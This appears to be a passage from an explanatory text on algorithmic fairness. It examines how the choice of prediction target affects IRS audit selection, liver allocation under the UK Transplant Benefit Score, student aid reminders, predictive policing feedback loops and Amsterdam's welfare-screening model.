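Missing records are one possible reason for the gap. The IRS uses birth certificates to check whether a taxpayer is related to a child. The father's details were missing for 53.6% of children on Black claimants' returns and 36.9% on other claimants' returns, while mothers' details were missing about equally often for both groups. This makes it harder to confirm that an eligible Black father qualifies for the credit. When Elzayn and colleagues removed six inputs whose values differed markedly by race, their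 model detected a similar amount of overclaimed credit with a much smaller racial gap. The IRS's own model is confidential, so outsiders can't tell whether removing the same inputs would work there.

When the target was total tax, prediction errors had the opposite effect. Black claimants' audit rate was 0.9 percentage points lower than other claimants' under the oracle and 1.3 points lower under the model. The choice of target can therefore change which group a model's errors disadvantage.

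### The case for targeting credits, and the IRS since the study

The credit target has a serious purpose. Estimates of the share of EITC payments that are improper have stayed around 25%, and the federal government lists the EITC and two other refundable credits as high-priority programmes because of improper payments. Cohn (2026), in *IRS improper payments on tax credits increased last year*, reported that the improper payment rate for refundable credits rose from 21.9% in 2024 to 26.5% in 2025, or about $28.1 billion. But as Elzayn and colleagues point out, Congress does not require the IRS to put credit errors ahead of other underreporting. The total-tax target also leaves out some payoffs, such as deterring small errors and sparing people who reported correctly.

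In 2023 the IRS announced plans to study whether it could audit business income by mail, which would make the total-tax target cheaper. *Things Really Are Getting Worse at IRS* (Williamson and Chen, 2026) reports that the agency lost a quarter of its workforce in 2025 and concludes that its capacity to enforce the tax code has declined. Audits brought in $3.5 billion less in the 2025 fiscal year, according to CBS News' *IRS audit revenue plunged following mass layoffs, Treasury watchdog finds*. Having fewer examiners makes cheap audits by mail more attractive to the agency, regardless of whether it thinks their target is the right one.

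*IRS tax audits hit the richest — and the poorest* (Hood, 2026) reported in September that audits are still concentrated at the two ends of the income scale. In the same month, *IRS's AI risk management needs to be improved* (Cohn, 2026) described a review that found the IRS had hundreds of uses for AI and had not yet assessed the risks of some of them. Because the agency keeps its selection methods secret, outsiders cannot easily check whether the target for EITC audits has changed.

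### Whether someone underreports, or by how much

An agency that settles on total underreported tax still has to choose whether to predict if a person underreports or by how much. Suppose it can audit one of three taxpayers.

| Taxpayer | Income | Chance of underreporting | Amount if they do | Expected amount | Cost of audit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | $20,000 | 90% | $1,000 | $900 | $25 |
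| Ben | $60,000 | 60% | $3,000 | $1,800 | $200 |
| Cara | $400,000 | 30% | $40,000 | $12,000 | $1,000 |

Two models can both be perfectly accurate and still rank people differently. A model that predicts whether someone underreports puts Ann first, while one that predicts how much they underreport puts Cara first, because her expected amount is 30% of $40,000, or $12,000.

*Algorithmic Fairness and Vertical Equity* (Black, Elzayn and colleagues, 2022) compared two targets using data from the IRS's random audits of taxpayers of all incomes. One target was whether a taxpayer had underreported by more than $200, and the other was the amount underreported. "Vertical equity" means treating people appropriately when their circumstances differ. Here the researchers thought that audit rates should generally rise with income, because underreporting is both more frequent and larger on average at higher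 incomes. Each model selected 0.644% of taxpayers, about 1.1 million people a year. The models included linear discriminant analysis, a simple technique similar to the one the IRS has long used, and random forests, which are more flexible and combine many decision trees.

| Target | Model | Tax found per year | Audits that find nothing substantial | Audit cost per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whether | Linear discriminant analysis | $6.1 billion | 12.8% | $210 million |
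| Whether | Random forest | $3.1 billion | 3.5% | $80 million |
| How much | Random forest | $10.2 billion | 23.3% | $500 million |

The random forest that predicted "whether" was very accurate, and only 3.5% of its audits would find nothing. But almost everyone it selected had a lower-middle or middle income, and nobody was in the top fifth, because errors on lower-middle and middle-income returns are easier to predict, even though they are smaller. The older technique was less accurate, but it found twice as much tax and selected more people with high incomes. As with hospital costs, predicting the target more accurately moved decisions further from the goal.

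Changing the target from whether people underreport to how much they underreport moved audits towards the highest incomes and more than tripled the tax found. Black and colleagues also tried to repair the original target with standard fairness constraints. When they required the model to catch the same share of underreporters in every income group, the tax found fell to $0.7 billion and the model still selected too few people with the highest incomes.

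Predicting the amount of underpaid tax leads to more audits that find none. At the rates in the table, about 260,000 people a year would go through such an audit, compared with 40,000 if the model predicted whether a taxpayer underpaid. An agency that cares most about leaving honest taxpayers alone has a reason to predict whether they underpaid, and the amount of tax found does not measure that benefit.

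Predicting whether taxpayers made an error, instead of how much money it involved, has a less consistent effect by race than by income. Elzayn and colleagues compared the two targets among EITC claimants. For total underreported tax, predicting "whether" raised Black claimants' audit rate relative to that of other claimants, but for overclaimed credits, it lowered that relative rate. Among claimants, the kind of error the IRS looked for affected the racial disparity more than the choice between "whether" and "how much" did.

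### When the budget is in dollars

The rules so far allocate a fixed number of audits. An agency with a fixed budget faces a different problem, because 40 audits like Ann's cost as much as one like Cara's. Ann's audit has an expected yield of $36 per dollar of cost and Cara's has $12, so ranking by return on cost puts Ann first again. Ranking by expected yield minus cost puts Cara first, with $11,000 against Ann's $875.

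Black and colleagues found the same pattern when they gave each model a budget of $125 million, roughly their estimate of what the IRS's audits had cost per year. Audits in the top tenth of incomes cost up to 41 times as much as the cheapest ones. Ranking by predicted amount used up the budget quickly and found $2.2 billion, less than the $3.7 billion found by ranking by the chance of underreporting. With both targets, dividing each prediction by the cost of the audit found far more, up to $21.1 billion, and selected almost only people with low incomes.

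The $21.1 billion is probably too high because it combines errors that examiners found in thorough random audits with the costs of ordinary audits, many of which consist of a letter about one or two items. Ordinary audits are also cheap partly because the IRS generally disallows the claim and closes the case if a taxpayer does not answer. Black and colleagues cite research in which up to 75% of EITC audits by mail ended with a finding against the taxpayer because of a missing reply, an undeliverable letter or insufficient evidence. Some of those taxpayers may have qualified for the credit. Elzayn and colleagues add that non-response is more common among Black taxpayers, so a model trained on the results of mailed audits could acquire label bias in addition to its omitted payoffs.

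### Combining several targets

An organisation that cannot settle on one target can combine several. A tool in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, helps decide which homeless people get housing first. It adds up three predictions for the next 12 months: inpatient mental health care, a jail booking, and four or more emergency room visits.

Watson-Daniels and colleagues give this approach a general form. For K targets, a person with characteristics x gets the score

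S(x) = α₁ŷ₁(x) + α₂ŷ₂(x) + … + α_K ŷ_K(x)

where each ŷ is the prediction for one target, converted to a common scale. The weights α cannot be negative and must add up to 1. A single target is the special case in which its weight is 1 and the others are 0. The organisation selects the people with the highest scores until it runs out of places.

The three taxpayers show how much can depend on the weights. Subtracting the average from each prediction and dividing by the standard deviation puts the two targets on the same scale:

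| Taxpayer | "Whether" score | "How much" score | Equal weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | 1.2 | −0.8 | 0.2 |
| Ben | 0 | −0.6 | −0.3 |
| Cara | −1.2 | 1.4 | 0.1 |

Suppose the agency can now afford two audits. It audits Ann and Ben if it predicts "whether", Cara and Ben if it predicts "how much", and Ann and Cara if it weights the two targets equally. Ben would be audited under either target alone, but not under the equal weighting. Comparing the two targets separately is therefore not enough to find everyone whose outcome depends on the choice.

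Watson-Daniels and colleagues call this dependence multi-target multiplicity. They measure it as the share of people who would be selected under some weights but not others. An optimisation program finds each person's highest and lowest possible ranks under the permitted weights. If only the highest rank falls within the number of available places, that person's selection depends on the weights.

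Developers can often build many models that predict the same outcome almost equally well but disagree about particular people. Earlier research on this multiplicity kept the target fixed. Watson-Daniels and colleagues compared it with the disagreement that comes from changing the target, using the synthetic version of the care-programme data, with total cost, avoidable cost and chronic conditions as targets. Changing the weights on the three targets could alter the decision for nearly 5% of patients. Switching between near-equal models of a single target could alter it for slightly above 2% when the target was total cost and just above 1% when it was chronic conditions.

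The percentages have different bases. By the paper's formulas, the 5% is a share of all patients, while the 1% and 2% are shares of the patients the best model selected. The direction of the result is still clear, because 5% of all patients is many more people than 2% of those selected. But it would be wrong to conclude from these percentages that the choice of target matters two or three times as much.

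### A chance to reduce disparity, or arbitrary decisions?

Watson-Daniels and colleagues used this freedom to search for the weights that would put the most Black patients in the top 3%. As in the 2019 study of the care programme, the models differed far more in the share of Black patients they selected than in the costs they captured. If several targets serve the goal about equally well, an organisation can choose the one that disadvantages a group least. American law can require organisations to consider such alternatives.

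In this case, searching for the best mixture of targets added little beyond choosing a good single target. The best mixture put 95% of the weight on chronic conditions, 5% on total cost and none on avoidable cost. Mixing helps more when the targets err in opposite directions. In a partly artificial test, the researchers biased one target towards young patients and another towards old ones, while the disadvantaged group was mostly middle-aged. A mixture could then select more of that group than either target alone.

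The freedom to choose among reasonable weights is awkward to explain to someone who loses out. A patient may ask why she was left out of the programme when another reasonable set of weights would have included her. The method that finds the weights most favourable to a group can also find the least favourable, and an organisation could present either result as the output of a sensible model.

Whether her exclusion is arbitrary depends on the reason for the weights. Two models that predict the same target equally well may differ only because of chance in how the developer built them, and then there is no reason to give her. But targets differ in substance, so a health system can explain why it puts illness before spending, and the IRS could explain why it looks for overclaimed credits before hidden income. People who reject the explanation can argue with it. The decision becomes arbitrary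 when nobody chose the target deliberately, or when the organisation cannot say why it preferred that target.

The opportunity also depends on the targets serving the goal equally well, which good predictions cannot establish. The tax-audit targets can at least be compared in dollars, and the total-tax target does better than the credit target on that measure, even leaving race aside. The care-programme data contain no such measure of how much each patient would gain from a place.

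Watson-Daniels and colleagues suggest also looking at the people who receive the same decision under all weights. When the programme had places for 10% of patients, more than half of those selected kept their place whatever the weights, though the share was smaller when there were fewer places. An organisation can defend the selections that don't change without deciding which target is best, and can focus on the patients whose selection depends on the weights.

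## Risk, benefit and the length of time counted

Ranking people by how much they would benefit from help requires predicting each person's outcome both with and without it. Many systems predict only the outcome without help. They rank people by risk and assume, as the care programme did, that the worst off have the most to gain. *The Relative Value of Prediction in Algorithmic Decision Making* (Perdomo, 2024) reports that more than half of American public schools use early warning systems to predict which students will drop out, so that counsellors can concentrate on them. A 1993 federal law requires states to predict which unemployed people will still be out of work when their regular benefits end, and to use that prediction when deciding who gets extra job training.

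### Two predictions for each person

Let Y be an outcome for which higher is better. Y(0) is its value if the person gets no help, and Y(1) is its value if they do. For a person with recorded characteristics x, the two quantities are:

Risk: E[Y(0) | x]

Benefit: E[Y(1) | x] − E[Y(0) | x]

A low expected outcome without help means a high risk, but that risk does not measure the effect of the help. Suppose a school has one counselling place and three students who might take it.

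| Student | Chance of graduating without counselling | Chance with counselling | Benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dev | 10% | 15% | 5 points |
| Ella | 50% | 65% | 15 points |
| Finn | 70% | 95% | 25 points |

Ranking by risk puts Dev first and Finn last, and ranking by benefit does the reverse. Perhaps Dev has already taken a full-time job, while Finn only needs someone to arrange an exam retake. If the school filled 100 places with students like Dev, 5 more would graduate, compared with 25 if it chose students like Finn.

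Ranking people by risk and ranking them by benefit give the same order if help removes the same fraction of everyone's risk. A vaccine that prevents 80% of deaths saves 8 lives per 100 people whose risk of dying is 10%, but fewer than 1 per 100 people whose risk is 1%, so it makes sense to vaccinate the people at highest risk first. Risk is also a safe guide in the first model in *Allocation Requires Prediction Only if Inequality Is Low* (Shirali, Abebe and Hardt, 2024). In that model, help raises everybody's welfare by the same amount up to a ceiling, so only people who are already doing well gain less. Shirali and colleagues add that there is little evidence that targeting individuals by risk works in practice. They cite research in which early warning systems in schools made accurate predictions but brought little improvement. The counselling may have been weak or given to the wrong students.

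High risk can even mean low benefit. Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues (2015) studied hip and knee replacements under Medicare in *Prediction Policy Problems*. The operation costs about $15,000 and recovery takes months, but the relief lasts for the rest of the patient's life, so a patient who dies within a year goes through most of the pain for little relief. They used earlier insurance claims to predict which patients would die between one and twelve months after surgery. Overall, 4.2% of patients died in that period, compared with 24% of the tenth with the highest predicted risk.

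They then simulated giving the operations of the riskiest tenth to eligible patients with a median risk. Across Medicare, this would have avoided 10,512 futile operations, but it would also have postponed surgery for 38,533 people who would have lived. The case for the switch assumes that high-risk patients would not gain more from each year with a new joint. Kleinberg and colleagues had only indirect evidence for this. High-risk patients had seen doctors about joint pain, and had physiotherapy or injections for it, about as often as other patients.

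### Reminders to renew student aid

An experiment can measure benefit directly. American students have to reapply for federal financial aid every year. In 2017 and 2018, the City University of New York and the organisation ideas42 randomly assigned community college students who had not yet reapplied to receive either the college's usual emails alone or extra emails and text messages as well. In *Machine Learning Who to Nudge*, Athey, Keleher and Spiess (2023) analysed the results for more than 53,000 students. The extra messages raised the share who applied by the June deadline from 37% to 43% in 2017 and from 38% to 50% in 2018.

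Because the messages went to students chosen at random, the researchers could estimate the benefit for a type of student by comparing similar students who did and did not get them. They then asked what the university would have achieved in 2017 if it could have sent the messages to only half of its students. They built each rule for choosing that half on one part of the data and evaluated it on another.

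| Half of students who get the messages | Share of the full gain achieved |
|---|---|
| Least likely to apply on time without them | Less than a third |
| Chosen at random | Half |
| Highest benefit, estimated by a causal forest | 68% |
| Highest benefit, estimated by a simple model built on risk | About 75% |

Choosing the students at highest risk did worse than choosing at random. In a college with 10,000 students, choosing by risk would have produced about 200 extra on-time applications, compared with about 470 when using a causal forest. A causal forest repeatedly splits students into groups whose responses to the messages differ as much as possible, then averages the results of thousands of such splits.

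The simple model did well because a reminder is a weak push, which matters most to people who are close to acting anyway. If p is a student's chance of applying on time, the model is

log(p / (1 − p)) = α(x) + βT

where T is 1 for students who get the messages and 0 for the others, and α(x) depends on the student's characteristics. The messages therefore multiply everyone's odds by the same factor. If that factor were 4/3, a student with a 5% chance would go up to 6.6%, one with a 50% chance to 57.1% and one with a 90% chance to 92.3%. The student in the middle gains 7.1 percentage points, while the others gain about 2 each.

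Risk was still useful as an input to this model because Athey and colleagues could predict it accurately, whereas the forest's direct estimates of benefit were noisy. But they needed the experiment to learn how risk and benefit were related. Before the experiment, a manager could plausibly have argued for starting with either the students least likely to apply or those most likely to. Starting with the most likely would have worked fairly well, but starting with the least likely would have worked badly. The margins of error are about eight percentage points either way, so the evidence that both benefit rules beat the lottery is stronger than the evidence about which of the two is better.

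Under the benefit rule, students who might or might not apply get the messages first, and those least likely to apply, some of whom may need the money most, come last. Athey and colleagues suggest that a college could develop different messages for students who respond less. The limit of messaging half the students was hypothetical. Reminders are cheap, and the researchers found no sign that they discouraged anyone, so the college could send them to everyone. Stronger help, such as an adviser who fills in the form with the student, might help a different group most.

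### Cash for the poorest, or for those it changes most

The same sum of money is worth more to a poorer household, so the case for ranking by risk is stronger for cash grants. Programmes in poor countries often use a proxy means test, a formula that estimates how poor a household is from things that are easy to observe. In *Targeting Impact versus Deprivation*, Haushofer, Niehaus and colleagues (2025) used data from a charity's cash programme in Kenya to learn two such tests, one to find the most deprived households and the other to find those whose lives the money would change most.

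Choosing between these aims requires a judgement about how much more a gain matters when it goes to someone poorer. Suppose a grant would raise yearly consumption by $100 if it went to a household living on $400 a year, or by $300 if it went to one living on $800. Someone who values every dollar equally would give the grant to the second household. The first should get it only if an extra dollar counts for more than three times as much there as in the second.

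Haushofer and colleagues concluded that targeting solely by deprivation was unattractive in this setting unless the planner's preferences were "extremely redistributive". They had put it more strongly in their 2022 working paper, writing that such targeting was generally unattractive even for a planner with highly redistributive preferences. Under both versions, a planner who cares enough about the poorest still has a reason to accept a smaller total gain. Targeting by impact moves grants from very poor households that would gain less to somewhat richer ones that would gain more.

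The working paper also reported that a planner who used simpler prediction models could reach different conclusions. Ranking by benefit is therefore a harder estimation problem, and errors can change who gets the money. The organisation also has to define benefit. The Kenyan study looked at several outcomes, and a household that gains most on one may not gain most on another.

### Two survival models and one score

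Since March 2018 the United Kingdom has offered most livers from brain-dead donors to the patients expected to gain the most life from them. In *Transplant benefit-based offering of deceased donor livers in the United Kingdom*, Allen, Taylor and colleagues say they believe this was the first scheme anywhere to offer organs based on a statistical prediction of benefit. Previously, livers went to transplant centres by region, and each centre chose among its patients by estimated need. Livers from donors whose hearts had stopped still go to individual centres.

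The ranking uses a number called the Transplant Benefit Score, which combines two statistical models. One predicts how long a patient would survive on the waiting list, and the other how long the same patient would survive after a transplant. Each produces a curve, S(t), that gives the chance of being alive at time t. The area under such a curve up to a given date is the average number of days that patients like this one live before that date. The score is the difference between the two areas over five years:

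Score = ∫₀⁵ S_transplant(t) dt − ∫₀⁵ S_waiting(t) dt

Using only the waiting-list model would rank patients by risk, with those closest to death first. Using only the other model would favour patients likely to do well after surgery, including some who could safely wait. Allen and colleagues simulated both rankings and a combined score on patients whose records they had not used to build the models. They chose the combined score after comparing deaths on the waiting list and years of life.

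### Why older patients score higher

Researchers modelled the scores of 1,808 patients with chronic liver disease whom the Scottish Liver Transplant Unit in Edinburgh had assessed since 2002, using synthetic data for some of the information. The two age groups had the same median score, 56, on UKELD, the standard British measure of severity. Their predicted survival differed greatly only if they did not receive a transplant.

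| Median, in days | Aged 60 or over | Aged 25 to 49 |
|---|---|---|
| Predicted survival with a transplant | 1,599 | 1,573 |
| Predicted survival without one | 263 | 861 |
| Difference between the two rows above | 1,336 | 712 |
| Transplant Benefit Score | 1,317 | 706 |

The last two rows differ slightly because the difference between two medians is not the same as the median difference. By either calculation, the older group's figure is almost twice as high.

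No patient can have more than five years, or 1,826 days, in the top row. Both groups come close to this limit, so their values in that row differ little. The waiting-list model accounts for 598 days of the 624-day difference between 1,336 and 712. With respect to age, a score designed to measure benefit therefore ranks people mostly by their risk of dying without a transplant.

The effect was large enough to outweigh how ill patients were. Some older patients could reach a score likely to bring an offer even though their disease was milder than the minimum for joining the list, a UKELD of 49. Many younger patients needed a UKELD above 60 to reach the same score. The American and continental European schemes in the comparison did not favour either age group.

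The waiting-list model may also be wrong about younger patients. It was trained on records of people waiting for a liver, and patients leave the list when they receive a transplant. If surgeons used to choose the young patients who were deteriorating fastest for transplant, the records of those who stayed on the list would make waiting look safer than it was.

### What a longer period would change

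Even if the models predicted perfectly, someone would still have to decide whether five years is the right length of time to count. Suppose there are two patients whose futures are known. The older one will live 1 year without a transplant and 12 years with one, and the younger one will live 3 years without and 25 years with.

| Period counted | Older patient's benefit | Younger patient's benefit |
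|---|---|---|
| 5 years | 4 years | 2 years |
| 10 years | 9 years | 7 years |
| 14 years | 11 years | 11 years |
| Whole life | 11 years | 22 years |

Counted over five years, the older patient's benefit is twice the younger patient's, but over a lifetime it is half. At ten years the older patient still benefits more, though by a smaller ratio, and the younger patient benefits more only when the period is longer than fourteen years. A modest extension might therefore disappoint younger patients who hope to move ahead.

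PSC Support's *NLOS Review* (2025), a joint statement by seven British patient groups, explains that the scheme's designers chose five years because they lacked longer-term data. The groups say this limit understates the benefit for younger people and ask for more weight on the years after the fifth, now that more data exist. A much longer period would be difficult to use because statisticians can observe 20-year survival only in patients who had their transplants 20 years ago, when surgery and drugs were different.

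There is also a reason to keep the period short. The score compares a transplant now with no transplant at all, but a patient who misses one liver may get another. In the invented example, the younger patient could wait three years for a second liver, while the older one could wait only one year. If the older patient gets the first liver and the younger one gets the next, both live. Counting whole lifetimes would give the first liver to the younger patient, and the older one might die before another arrived.

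This defence counts the danger of death as the only harm of waiting. The patient groups' statement includes an account from someone who had a transplant at 39 after more than three years on the list, and who by the second year was too ill to work and could do little except nap on the sofa. The groups want the scheme to consider quality of life, though they acknowledge that it is hard to measure comparably across different liver diseases. The score counts a day of such illness the same as a day in good health, so it tends to understate how much a transplant helps people who are very unwell but not close to death.

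### Deaths on the waiting list since 2018

The scheme's main defence is its record. Allen and colleagues found that deaths on the waiting list fell significantly in its first two years, that patients lived longer from the day they joined the list, and that survival after transplant did not worsen. The scheme also gave more livers to older patients and fewer to younger ones, and death rates became equal across the age range. Someone who thinks that age should not affect a patient's chance of dying while waiting can regard that as a success.

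Later figures are less clear. The table uses data from the *National Liver Offering Scheme Ninety Month Review*, produced in October 2025 by NHS Blood and Transplant, the public body that runs the scheme. It covers adults who joined the list for a non-emergency transplant. The deaths include patients whom doctors took off the list because their condition had worsened.

| Year of joining | Transplant within one year | Died or too ill within one year | Died or too ill within two years |
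|---|---|---|---|
| 2014/15 | 65% | 11% | 14% |
| 2015/16 | 67% | 10% | 12% |
| 2016/17 | 71% | 11% | – |
| 2018/19 | 74% | 6% | 9% |
| 2019/20 | 70% | 8% | 9% |
| 2020/21 | 61% | 12% | 14% |
| 2021/22 | 59% | 9% | 11% |
| 2022/23 | 60% | 9% | 12% |
| 2023/24 | 61% | 8% | 13% (first half of the year) |

Deaths within one year are still below the level before the scheme, even though a smaller share of patients now get a transplant in that time, as would be expected if livers were reaching the patients in most immediate danger. But deaths within two years have returned to their earlier range, and the share of patients still waiting after a year has risen from 14% of those who joined in 2016/17 to 26% of those who joined in 2023/24. The scheme may therefore now be delaying some deaths instead of preventing them. Survival one year after a transplant has not changed significantly. The pandemic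 disrupted transplants in 2020 and 2021, and a before-and-after comparison cannot isolate the effect of the score.

### Revisions and the return to need

NHS Blood and Transplant has revised the score without changing the period it counts. In October 2022 it updated the estimates behind both survival models. In May 2023 it set the factor for whether a patient was in hospital to zero in the models for patients without cancer. The patient groups also mention an adjustment for people with liver cancer, whom the original formula had unintentionally affected, and ask whether it has worked.

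A formal review has since proposed something more far-reaching. PSC Support's *NLOS*, a response to a draft of the review, supports its recommendation of a score based on need. The charity represents people with primary sclerosing cholangitis, a disease of the bile ducts that doctors often diagnose in early adulthood, and it reports that these patients commonly wait longer than others. According to its response, the draft recommends that:

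- the score should include quality of life and clinical factors beyond UKELD;
- the scheme should stop using age as an unadjusted variable;
- patients should be able to appeal against their priority.

A score based on need would probably help younger patients. The two age groups in the Edinburgh data had the same median UKELD, so ranking by that measure alone would remove most of the older group's advantage. Some older patients would wait longer, and deaths on the list could rise because the models predict that these patients would die sooner without a transplant. The draft also treats the risk of death as an incomplete measure of need, so the designers of the new scheme would have to decide how many points to give for a patient's daily suffering. PSC Support agrees with the review that no validated tool exists for measuring quality of life in this setting.

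NHS Blood and Transplant's *Summary from Statistics and Clinical Research* (2025) shows that in November its statisticians were still working out what effects the recommendations would have. Manas (2025) announced in the *Medical Director Bulletin* for December 2025 and January 2026 that the review was complete and that Ian Rowe and Lisa Mumford would lead its implementation. Mumford heads the organisation's statistical studies of transplants, and Rowe helped model the Edinburgh patients' scores.

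## Past decisions used as the target

The survival models behind the liver score predict what happens to patients, but many other models predict an institution's decisions, such as hiring an applicant, arresting a suspect or opening a fraud investigation. These decisions depend partly on what the person had done or could do, and partly on whom the institution looked at and how its staff judged them. A model that predicts these decisions well therefore scores people partly by how the institution treated similar people in the past.

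In the 1980s St George's, a medical school in London, screened applicants with a program based on its own earlier admissions decisions. *Falsifying Discriminant Validity of Predictive Algorithms* recounts that the program learned to screen out women and racial minorities. Amazon later built a recruiting tool that penalised applications from women's colleges. These are two of the best-known cases, and both institutions gave up their programs.

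Ordinary testing tends to miss this problem. Suppose an employer tests its models on 200 past applications held back from training, and the staff's only mistakes on them were rejecting 20 suitable women. A model that copies every staff decision scores 100%, while one that judges every applicant's suitability correctly disagrees with the staff 20 times and scores 90%.

Weerts (2026) explains in *Algoritmes en Discriminatie*, a report for the Dutch human rights institute, that a dataset alone cannot show why a target is associated with a group. The staff who made the decisions may have treated the group differently, or the group may really differ because of inequality elsewhere in society. Telling the two apart requires knowing how the records came about. Past decisions can also go out of date, for example when a new law changes who qualifies for a benefit.

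### Outcomes known only for the people selected

An employer never finds out how the applicants it turned away would have done. This is the selective labels problem, in which outcomes are known only for people whom earlier decisions selected. In *Hiring as Exploration*, Li, Raymond and Bergman (2020) studied it at a large American company that recruits for consulting, financial analysis and data science. Recruiters there reject 95% of applicants based on their CVs, and about one interview in ten leads to a hire. Out of 1,000 applicants, the company hires about 5, and it learns whether an interview would have led to a hire only for the 50 it interviews.

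A developer who wants to train a screening model has to do something about those 950:

- Predict who gets an interview. Everyone then has a label, but the target is the recruiter's choice.
- Predict who gets hired, and count everyone without an interview as a failure. This adds 950 failures, all of them people whom nobody met.
- Predict who gets hired, using only the 50. The label now records what happened at an interview, but the developer has to assume that rejected applicants would have done as well as interviewed applicants with similar CVs.

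Li and colleagues describe the first two methods as common, but reject them in favour of the third because both confuse a recruiter's decision with the quality of that decision. They cite earlier research that found the first two tend to be more biased against racial minorities.

The third method goes wrong if recruiters use information missing from the data. Suppose 50 theatre graduates apply, and a recruiter interviews the 5 who wrote unusually good covering letters. If the company hires 2 of them, a model without access to the letters will estimate a 40% chance for all 50. If the recruiter had interviewed no theatre graduates, the model would have to extrapolate their chances from other applicants' results.

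Selective labels tend to hurt the people an institution investigates most. Weerts reports that Dutch officials checking student grants selected students with a non-European migration background for home visits six times as often as students of Dutch or European origin. In a hypothetical example, 4% of students break the rules in each of two groups of 10,000. If officials visit 30% of the first group and 5% of the second, and detect every violation among the students they visit, they record 120 violations in the first group and 20 in the second. A model that treats unvisited students as honest will rate the first group six times as risky as the second.

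Dividing violations by visits would give 4% for both groups if officials chose whom to visit at random within each group. Officials who are good at picking out suspicious cases don't meet that condition, which is why random audits like the IRS's are useful.

### Arrests and offences

Arrests have the same problem, because they depend on police attention as well as on offending. Leaving wrongful arrests aside, the chance that a person has an arrest on record is

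P(arrest) = P(offence) × P(arrest | offence)

where the last term is the chance that an offence leads to an arrest. If 10% of people in each of two groups commit an offence, and an offence leads to arrest 20% of the time in one group and 40% in the other, the arrest rates are 2% and 4%. A model trained on arrests will learn that the second group is twice as dangerous. Weerts notes that stops which officers make on their own initiative also affect the figures.

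Arrests do not track violent offending equally across races, although developers of risk scores for courts sometimes argue that violent crimes are safer to use because police investigate them wherever they happen. In *On the Validity of Arrest as a Proxy for Offense* (2021), Fogliato and colleagues used police records of violent incidents in 16 American states from 2007 to 2016 to compare how often incidents with Black and White offenders led to an arrest. The size of the gap, and even its direction, depended on the characteristics of the crime, and arrest rates also varied widely from place to place, so no single correction would fix the problem. The study covers only crimes known to the police.

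Police records of drug crime depend heavily on where officers go, because drug crime seldom has a victim who calls the police. Lum and Isaac (2016), in *To Predict and Serve?*, compared these records in Oakland, California, with estimates of drug use based on a national survey. Estimated drug use was spread fairly evenly over the city, while the police records clustered in a few neighbourhoods with mostly non-White residents. Lum and Isaac then ran a published crime-prediction algorithm on the police records. It would have sent officers back to much the same neighbourhoods, and Black residents would have been subject to the extra policing at about twice the rate of White residents.

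### Three rounds of patrols

A model that determines where police patrol also determines where the next crime records come from. Suppose two districts, North and South, have the same amount of crime, and a patrol shift has an even chance of finding an incident in either district. Because police used to patrol North more, the records start with 60 incidents there and 40 in South. The police have 100 shifts per round and add any incidents they find to the records.

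The table covers two rules. The police divide their shifts in proportion to recorded incidents under the first rule, and send every shift to the district with the most recorded incidents under the second.

| | Proportional: North | Proportional: South | North's share | Top district only: North | Top district only: South | North's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 60 | 40 | 60% | 60 | 40 | 60% |
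| After round 1 | 90 | 60 | 60% | 110 | 40 | 73% |
| After round 2 | 120 | 80 | 60% | 160 | 40 | 80% |
| After round 3 | 150 | 100 | 60% | 210 | 40 | 84% |

In the first round of the proportional rule, officers record 30 incidents in 60 shifts in North and 20 in 40 shifts in South. North's share stays at 60%, so the new data never correct the old imbalance, and people in North remain 1.5 times as likely to meet a patrol. The gap in recorded incidents grows from 20 to 50, which a police chief could easily mistake for rising crime in North. Sending everyone to the top district is worse, because the records become more lopsided each round and seem to confirm the model's prediction.

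Dividing incidents by shifts corrects the proportional version, since police find one incident for every two shifts in each district. It doesn't help in the other version, where no one has patrolled South since the model was introduced.

*Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign et al., 2018) uses an urn to model how patrols find crimes partly by luck. The urn holds balls of two colours, one for each district. The police draw a ball, patrol the matching district, and add another ball of that colour if they discover a crime. If one district has even slightly more crime than the other, its colour eventually fills nearly the whole urn, and that district gets nearly all the patrols. Crimes reported by residents slow this process but do not stop it. The researchers correct for it by giving a discovered incident less weight the more likely the police were to patrol that district anyway.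 The mixture in the urn then settles at the true ratio of crime rates.

### "Worth investigating" in Amsterdam

Amsterdam tried harder than most governments to avoid these problems. In 2019 the city began designing Smart Check, a model to screen welfare applications. Until then, a caseworker had read each application and passed suspicious ones to investigators, who can demand bank records, summon applicants to city hall and visit their homes unannounced. More than half of these investigations found no wrongdoing, according to Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025). The city wanted to investigate fewer people and find wrongdoing in a larger share of cases.

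The city trained the model on the results of 3,400 earlier investigations to predict whether an application was "investigation-worthy". This label covered more than fraud, since an investigation could also end with corrected paperwork or a lower payment. A council of benefit recipients and their advocates, which opposed the project, put fraud at around 3% of applications. Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* recounts that city officials admitted the labelling was open to subjective interpretation. Investigators had labelled more than half of the training cases as worth investigating, whereas caseworkers flagged only about 7% of people in ordinary practice.

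Smart Check used 15 inputs covering applicants' addresses and housing, earlier benefits, assets and income, according to the Algorithm Register's *Researchworthiness*, the city's public description of the model. The designers left out gender, nationality and age, and avoided postcodes because these can reveal ethnic background. They also chose a type of model that lets staff inspect how each input affects the score. Applications that scored above 0.56 went to the investigators.

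In 2022 the city ran the model on about a year of recent applications, and experts re-examined the ones it flagged, with no consequences for the applicants. The city also let Lighthouse Reports' journalists design their own tests, which officials ran on the confidential data. The results for the original model were:

| | Dutch citizens | Others |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of the whole group | 13.7% | 17.7% |
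| Wrongly flagged, as a share of people with nothing to investigate | 25.9% | 43.9% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of people flagged | 39.6% | 33.3% |

People without Dutch citizenship do worse on the measures in the first three rows, and Dutch citizens do worse on the last. The city judged the model by the second row because it wanted to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly. On that measure, non-Dutch applicants fared about 30% worse than Dutch ones, applicants with a non-Western nationality fared almost twice as badly as those with a Western one, and men fared 14% worse than women.

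If 13.7% of all Dutch applicants are 25.9% of the Dutch applicants with nothing to investigate, then 53% of Dutch applicants had nothing to investigate and the other 47% were labelled "worth investigating". The same calculation shows that 60% of non-Dutch applicants had that label. Non-Dutch applicants may have made more errors, perhaps because the forms were in a foreign language, or investigators may have judged the same errors more harshly. The fairness test could not show which explanation was right, because it also relied on city staff to decide which flags were wrong.

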